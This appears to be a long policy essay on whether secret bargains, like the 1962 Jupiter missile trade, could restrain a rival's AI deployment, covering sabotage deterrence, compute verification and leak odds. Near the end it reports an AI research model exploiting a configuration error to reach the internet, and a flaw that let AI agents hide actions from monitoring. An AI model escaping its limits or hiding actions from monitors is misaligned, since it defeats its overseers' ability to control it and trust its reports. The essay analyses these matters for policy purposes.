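| Classified annex | Legislators cleared to read the text | The same members, who can compare it with the public agreement | An oral promise leaves no text, or officials treat it as a separate matter |
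| Automatic disclosure date | Everyone, but later | Voters, after the government has acted | Officials extend the deadline or keep no record |
| Secret talks, then public ratification | Everyone, before the terms bind | The whole legislature, which can refuse | Publicity ruins the deal, or a side promise stays out of the text |

A closed briefing is the quickest arrangement. Nine Americans knew about the Jupiter trade, and telling the party leaders of both houses would have raised the number to 13. Sagar calls this kind of oversight "mediation", because citizens delegate it to legislators or judges. However, the overseers depend on the executive for their information, and a president may prefer to brief only friendly members. *Secret Government* argues that legislators should deliberate behind closed doors only if there are specific ways to hold them to account from outside and a careful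 method of choosing participants.

A briefing also puts legislators in a difficult position if a minister later lies in public testimony, because they cannot correct the lie without disclosing the secret. The arrangement works better if officials agree to decline to answer public questions about the secret term instead of denying it.

A classified annex lets members of Congress study the exact wording and compare it with the public agreement. Members who hear only a summary cannot tell whether it leaves something out. The Case-Zablocki Act already covers side letters, but perhaps not spoken political assurances. Requiring every significant promise to be written down would close that gap, but it would also create a document that could leak.

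An automatic disclosure date suits a promise that a government can fulfill with a single action. If a law had required disclosure after one year, Americans would have learned of the Jupiter trade in October 1963, six months after the last missile left Turkey. Kennedy would have had to defend it before the next presidential election, and Khrushchev, who was still in office, could have claimed some credit. Knowing this might also have made Kennedy less willing to offer the trade. A minister who expects the records to be released during his career has a good reason to decline to answer a question rather than lie.

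The same rule would work badly for Israel's permanent promise, because publishing the terms could end an understanding that depends on silence. A legislature could instead require a small committee to renew its consent every few years. The committee would then have regular chances to object, though voters would still not know about the promise.

Secret talks followed by public ratification give citizens the most control, because the legislature can reject the terms before they take effect. Negotiators can still explore concessions in private, as the Americans and Iranians did in Oman. This arrangement would have helped little in October 1962, when Kennedy did not even have time to consult Turkey.

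Ratification also covers only what the government submits. The vote on SALT I did not cover the private clarification, because Congress never received it. When a bargain goes to a public vote, the government must therefore also be required to give legislators every side agreement, in a classified annex if necessary.

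## Whether a covert bargain could restrain a rival's deployment of advanced AI

Suppose a government has strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and fears how the rival will use it. Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, called this the "rival AI deployment problem" and described three responses. The government can accept the deployment, seek an agreement before it happens, or threaten coercion such as sanctions, sabotage or military strikes.

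A state that lets a rival deploy advanced AI has to live with the rival's safety precautions and goals. Great powers seldom accept that, although the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Coercion may only delay a determined rival, and it could lead to war. Belfield therefore thought an agreement might be the least bad option. In his outline, no state would deploy a system before proving that it behaved as intended, and the major states would agree on what they could use it for. He left open whether the states could make these promises credible.

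Belfield assumed that advanced AI arrives suddenly as a single system, that states control it, that at least one state feels threatened by another's deployment, and that each state knows with high confidence how far its rival has got. He chose some of these assumptions to sharpen the problem, and thought gradual progress more plausible. State control was a poor description of the United States by late 2026, when private companies were building the leading models. The assumption that states know their rivals' progress is also doubtful, and a secret bargain depends heavily on it because the parties can't ask outsiders to help them monitor each other.

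Belfield drew his lessons from open inspection regimes such as New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither he nor the studies of AI verification discussed below propose a secret deal, so applying the Jupiter trade or the Israeli understanding to AI is an inference. It rests on two untested assumptions. The first is that a hidden limit on AI, like one on missiles, is more likely to hold if the rival can see compliance from outside. The second is that company staff could carry out a term they know nothing about, as American air force crews did in 1963.

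### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think rivals could restrain each other without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let that rival gain sole control of AI far more capable than people. A state that expects such sabotage has less reason to seek dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

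Their ladder of escalation starts with espionage and moves up to covert attacks that spoil a training run, open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them, physical strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Covert attacks are easy to disguise because training runs often go wrong by themselves. Burying a data centre would not protect it well, since construction would take years longer and insiders or hackers could still damage it.

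Deterrence of this kind still needs some diplomacy. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know that the other is ready to attack, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also suggest formal understandings against fortifying data centres, and think that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because, without verification, each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work.

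However, a rival can only deter what it can see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) sets out four difficulties. Chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm can achieve more with less hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than its American competitors. A breakthrough might also come faster than spies can report it. Research is spread over many laboratories, and a state that spies on a rival to watch its progress could also steal its methods, which would make the rival more hostile.

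These difficulties could produce two kinds of error. A government might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing. A government that fears the second error has a reason to strike early, and a rival that knows this has a reason to strike first.

The same lack of information would weaken a covert bargain, since a government that cannot tell when to sabotage a rival's project also cannot tell whether the rival is keeping a promise to delay it. But a government that misjudges its rival under a bargain may resume its own work, while under MAIM it may attack a data centre. Attacks can also make later checking harder, as when inspectors lost access to Iran's nuclear sites after they were bombed.

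### What a rival could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A verifier must confirm that a state has described its declared computing accurately and that it has no large undeclared computing. The report covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

Locating data centres is the check a state can most easily carry out alone, because satellites can watch construction and detect heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that a state would find it difficult to conceal a site with computing power equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, though nobody could rule one out with full confidence. The paper sorts search methods into those a state can use unilaterally, those that need access to the other state's airspace, and those that need help from utilities. Only the unilateral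 methods suit a secret bargain, because flights and requests for electricity records would involve many more people.

A search for buildings can also miss computing that is spread across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer to track the chips, which come from a narrow supply chain. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is far above the few thousand chips that count as large-scale computing.

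Chips could also help verify their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in a chip's replies would show roughly how far it was from each server, though anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies. Inspectors could already count chips and install cameras today, but they would need permission to enter the sites.

A verifier who knows where the chips are may still not know what they are being used for. One remedy is to account for the chips' computing time. The operator declares every job, and the verifier re-runs a sample on computers that both sides trust. The verifier then checks whether enough unexplained time remains for a forbidden training run.

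A hypothetical site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If checks account for 6.5 million, 0.7 million are unexplained, so a forbidden run that needs 3 million could not have happened there. But five such sites working together would have 3.5 million unexplained hours, so the verifier has to check all the sites, not only the largest.

Devices attached to the chips could help by intercepting data passing between chips or measuring their power use. Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 might have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for training a large model jointly with other groups. This would require access to the building but not to the operator's code.

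These methods work better for training than for deployment. A large training run needs many chips for weeks or months, so a government may notice it before it ends. A finished model is a file that can be copied, so a verifier checking how a rival uses it needs to know about every copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the file inside one data centre and watching that centre closely. To check that a model passed its safety tests, the verifier also has to confirm that the tested model is the one in use.

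Anyone can see whether a company has released a model to the public, but not whether an army, a spy agency or the developer's own researchers are using it privately. A promise to delay a release would therefore limit what the state shows more than what it has, like Israel's promise not to test or announce a bomb.

Physical inspections would close some of these gaps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and no government could run such a system in secret.

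People are the other source of evidence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews simple, with good precedents, and think the programmes could start with little preparation. Nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous reporting channels and sting operations. It warns that secret AI research looks harder to find than past weapons programmes, since it needs relatively few chips and has no other notable physical footprint.

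None of these studies asks which methods could support a hidden bargain, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Method | For training | For deployment | Could it stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spying | Finds large sites; may reveal plans | May reveal private use | Yes |
| Tracking chips | Limits the size of a hidden run | Limits how many copies a rival can run | Partly, if governments already hold the records |
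| Checking workloads | Tests whether a run broke the limit | Tests which model is running, if the verifier knows every copy | No, because companies must cooperate |
| Inspections | Count chips and protect devices | Guard the model file | No, because staff see the inspectors |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Can reveal a secret run | Can reveal secret use | No, because staff must know the rule |

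A covert bargain would have to rely on spying, satellites and whatever chip records each government already had. It would also lose most whistleblowers, because engineers who don't know about a limit can't report that their company has broken it. Any engineer who did know about the limit could expose the bargain.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, doubts that even an open agreement could work. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has no equivalent of the tonnage that navies counted in the 1920s, and that nobody could tell a compliant research programme from a violating one. That claim is too strong for the largest training runs, which need chips, power and coordination on an industrial scale. But the paper's example of Soviet biological weapons is a fair warning for a secret bargain. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban, which had no inspectors,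 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, defends monitoring training computation for now, but not as a permanent measure of capability, because models can improve by spending longer on each answer, without a new training run. He also extends Coe and Vaynman's point that inspections expose secrets. Better AI tools would help a verifier detect cheating, but also infer a laboratory's schedule or a country's weak points from the same records. The inspected state would then hand over less, its rival would have more doubts and ask for more access, and opponents at home could use those doubts to block a deal. Daley notes that in early 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. They never agreed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

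The timing of detection also matters because, as Daley points out, a system that detects a forbidden run after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning. A state can't be sure of recovering every copy of a model, whereas a missile that returns to Cuba can be removed again.

### A private concession for a delay

If a Chinese laboratory were about to deploy a powerful AI system, Washington could privately offer to let China buy better chips in return for a six-month delay. Both governments would present the chip sales as ordinary trade policy. Chips are a plausible thing to trade, but more licences for Nvidia's H200 would be worth little to Beijing. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese firms were ordering few of them. Washington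 would therefore have to offer a newer chip or restore the access to overseas data centres that it had just restricted.

China could easily verify that the United States was keeping its side of the bargain, because Chinese companies would receive the chips. The United States could see whether the laboratory had released its system, but would need spies to learn whether the army was using it. The bargain would have a fixed end, like the Jupiter promise, and would not need to survive many changes of government. Licensing officials and chip companies could do their part without knowing the reason, so perhaps 20 Americans would need to know about the exchange.

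The cover story would be the weakest part of the bargain. Chip controls have been a public dispute in Washington, so if the government suddenly relaxed them, members of Congress would ask what the country had received in return. They might suspect favours to a chip company before an AI bargain. Officials could answer truthfully and expose the secret term, or answer falsely, as Rusk did in 1963.

The exchange would also favor China. After six months it could deploy its system and keep the chips, which would help it train the next one. Delivering the chips in monthly batches would reduce this risk, since Washington could stop deliveries if China deployed the system early. But Beijing could also threaten to reveal the deal, which would hurt the president far more than Xi.

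Kennedy gave up obsolete missiles that he wanted to replace anyway. A concession on advanced chips would be a much greater sacrifice than those in the historical cases, because chips are among the main things the United States and China are competing over. If the laboratory needed six months of testing regardless, China might lose little by agreeing to the delay, but Washington would then gain very little in return for its concession.

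### Matching limits that neither side announces

The two governments might instead agree that, for a year, neither would allow a training run above a certain size. Each would pass the limit on to its own laboratories and say nothing in public. Neither would hand over anything valuable, and each could go back to its old plans if it caught the other cheating.

Each side could find most of the other's largest data centres but couldn't see what those centres were running. A cluster training a model might look much the same from space as one answering users' questions. Without checks on workloads, both governments would depend on spies inside the companies. The limit would also weaken as better algorithms got more out of the same computation, and the negotiators would have to meet again to lower it.

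Far more people would have to know the secret. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models. A government might tell only those close to the limit, but any laboratory left out could cross it by accident. At each laboratory, managers would have to cancel or shrink a planned training run, and the engineers who prepared it would want to know why. If 40 people learned the reason at each of a dozen laboratories, 480 would know on the American side alone.

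A cover story for a secret limit on deployment would be easy to find. Companies postpone models because of disappointing results, safety tests or a shortage of chips, and outsiders seldom know which explanation is true. But a laboratory that was secretly breaking the limit could use the same excuses to explain why it had released nothing.

Private concessions and matching limits would both be harder to observe from outside than the Jupiter trade, because the important act takes place inside a computer. The concession does better than matching limits on duration and numbers, but worse on cover. Neither comes close to meeting all the conditions that helped earlier bargains hold.

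### How long could 500 people keep quiet?

A simple calculation shows how sensitive a secret is to the number of people who share it. Nine Americans knew about the Jupiter trade, and it took a little over a quarter of a century for one of them to confirm it fully. Suppose that nine people have an even chance of keeping a secret for 27 years, that each is equally likely to leak in any year, and that one person's decision doesn't affect another's. If r is the yearly leak rate for one person, then

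e^(−r × 9 × 27) = 0.5

so r is 0.693 divided by 243, or about 0.29% a year. For N people over t years, the chance that nobody talks is e^(−rNt). With 500 people and one year, that is about 24%.

The physicist David Robert Grimes built a similar model in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), using three exposed secrets, including the American surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed. His lowest estimate was about four leaks per million people per year, roughly 700 times lower than the rate from the nine Americans.

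| Who knows, and for how long | Chance of secrecy at 0.29% | Chance at Grimes's lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people for three months | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 people for three months | 70% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 people for one year | 24% | 99.8% |
| 500 people for five years | Under 0.1% | 99% |

Much of the gap comes from differences in who was counted. The nine Americans all knew the whole secret. For the surveillance case, Grimes counted about 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew little about the programmes and could not have revealed them. Including them lowers the rate per person. His highest rate, from misconduct at the FBI's forensic laboratory, was about 60 times his lowest. At the highest rate, 500 people would have roughly an 89% chance of keeping a secret for a year.

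Neither model is a forecast. The even chance over 27 years is an assumption, and a single case could also fit a rate several times higher or lower. Grimes could study only secrets that came out. Both models assume that people act independently, although one resignation can encourage others and a shared loyalty can keep a whole group silent. They also leave out exposure by someone who was never told the secret, such as a reporter who notices a pattern in chip licences or a senator who compares documents, as Jackson did in 1974.

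The calculation is still useful for comparing bargains. Whatever the true rate, 20 people keeping a secret for three months create a hundredth of the exposure of 500 people keeping one for a year. A short concession that a few officials arrange is much easier to hide than a limit that every laboratory has to follow.

### Private companies and the pause of 2026

Once Italy and Turkey had agreed to give up their Jupiter missiles in 1963, the Pentagon could order air force crews to dismantle them without explaining the real reason. An American president who wanted to delay an AI model would have to persuade a private company or find a legal power to compel it. The company has investors, waiting customers and competitors who may not have received the same request. Its lawyers would probably want something in writing. In an open agreement of the kind Daley describes, national law would bind the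 laboratories and cloud providers. That would settle most of these questions, but it would also make the limit public.

China's government would have an easier time. According to AI Frontiers, the leading Chinese firms have close ties to the state and must assist it when asked, and China's security services face fewer restrictions at home. The American side would therefore be more exposed to leaks. American intelligence would also find it harder than Chinese intelligence to learn whether the other side's laboratories were keeping their promises.

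People in American AI companies also talk about restraint in public. Salib and Goldstein (2026) note in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development in September 2026. In November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the paper on sabotage, published his warning about losing control. Staff who want a slowdown might cooperate with a secret one, or might reveal it to encourage a larger one. Baker and colleagues cite reports that AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers, so these public statements do not mean that every employee is free to talk.

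OpenAI, by contrast, announced its pause that September. The company stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause suggests that a leading developer can stop quickly and say so publicly without an agreement with a rival. But pausing for 11 days to fix a security problem is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a finished product for six months.

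OpenAI did not disclose until 23 October that it had resumed frontier AI training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For about three weeks, members of the public who knew about the pause had no official word that it was over. This suggests that a company could keep a short delay quiet, or quietly end one. A rival government would also have trouble detecting either unless it had better sources.

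The episode also shows a problem with relying on company records. Two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. A company could therefore sincerely but wrongly report that it was keeping to a limit. The reviewers found the flaw because OpenAI gave them access, and a covert bargain could not easily include such outside reviews.

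### When secrecy would help

Secrecy is most useful in a crisis that lasts only days. If Washington learned on a Monday that a Chinese system would go into military use on Friday, it would have no time to negotiate inspection rights or pass a law. A private call between the two leaders could delay deployment by several weeks. They would have only their existing satellites, spies and export records to check compliance, so they would lose little verification by keeping the terms secret for that long.

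A covert bargain could also save face for both leaders. President Trump told an audience in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and a public limit would contradict him. Salib argues that China will refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Xi could give way to such a threat more easily if it were made privately, as Kurizaki's model of private threats suggests. A quiet concession on chips would also let him show colleagues that he had gained something.

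A US president would have less reason to hide restraint on AI from voters than Kennedy had to hide the Jupiter trade. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cites an Associated Press-NORC poll from October in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slow. A president who announced a delay might gain support. He or she would be more likely to want to hide selling chips to China in return, which the poll didn't cover.

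The two governments could therefore use secrecy more narrowly than in either invented bargain. They could announce the delay, keep only the concession private for a fixed period, and brief the leaders of Congress. Employees would then know that their laboratory was supposed to be waiting and could report a breach. The arrangement would resemble the end of the Cuban missile crisis, when the world could watch the Soviet missiles leave. Legislators would still face the difficulties of a closed briefing, and the governments would still need a truthful way to decline questions about chips.

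The case for openness is stronger when the promised restraint is longer or more demanding. Inspections, workload checks and whistleblower protections all depend on a publicly known rule. A year-long limit would also affect workers, investors and patients waiting for new medicines, who would have had no chance to object. The companies would be carrying out national policy because of a private request that a court or a new president might not recognise.

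Other countries would also matter more the longer the bargain lasted. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. A secret six-month bargain between Washington and Beijing could therefore work without other countries. A longer one would need help from the states that host data centres or make chips, and they could not knowingly help enforce a limit that was kept secret from them.

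A government outside the bargain might also see both great powers stop publicizing their newest models and wrongly conclude that each was hiding a breakthrough. It might then speed up its own AI development or, if it followed the logic of MAIM, attack a laboratory that had in fact paused its work. If the limit were public, the government would at least have another explanation to check.
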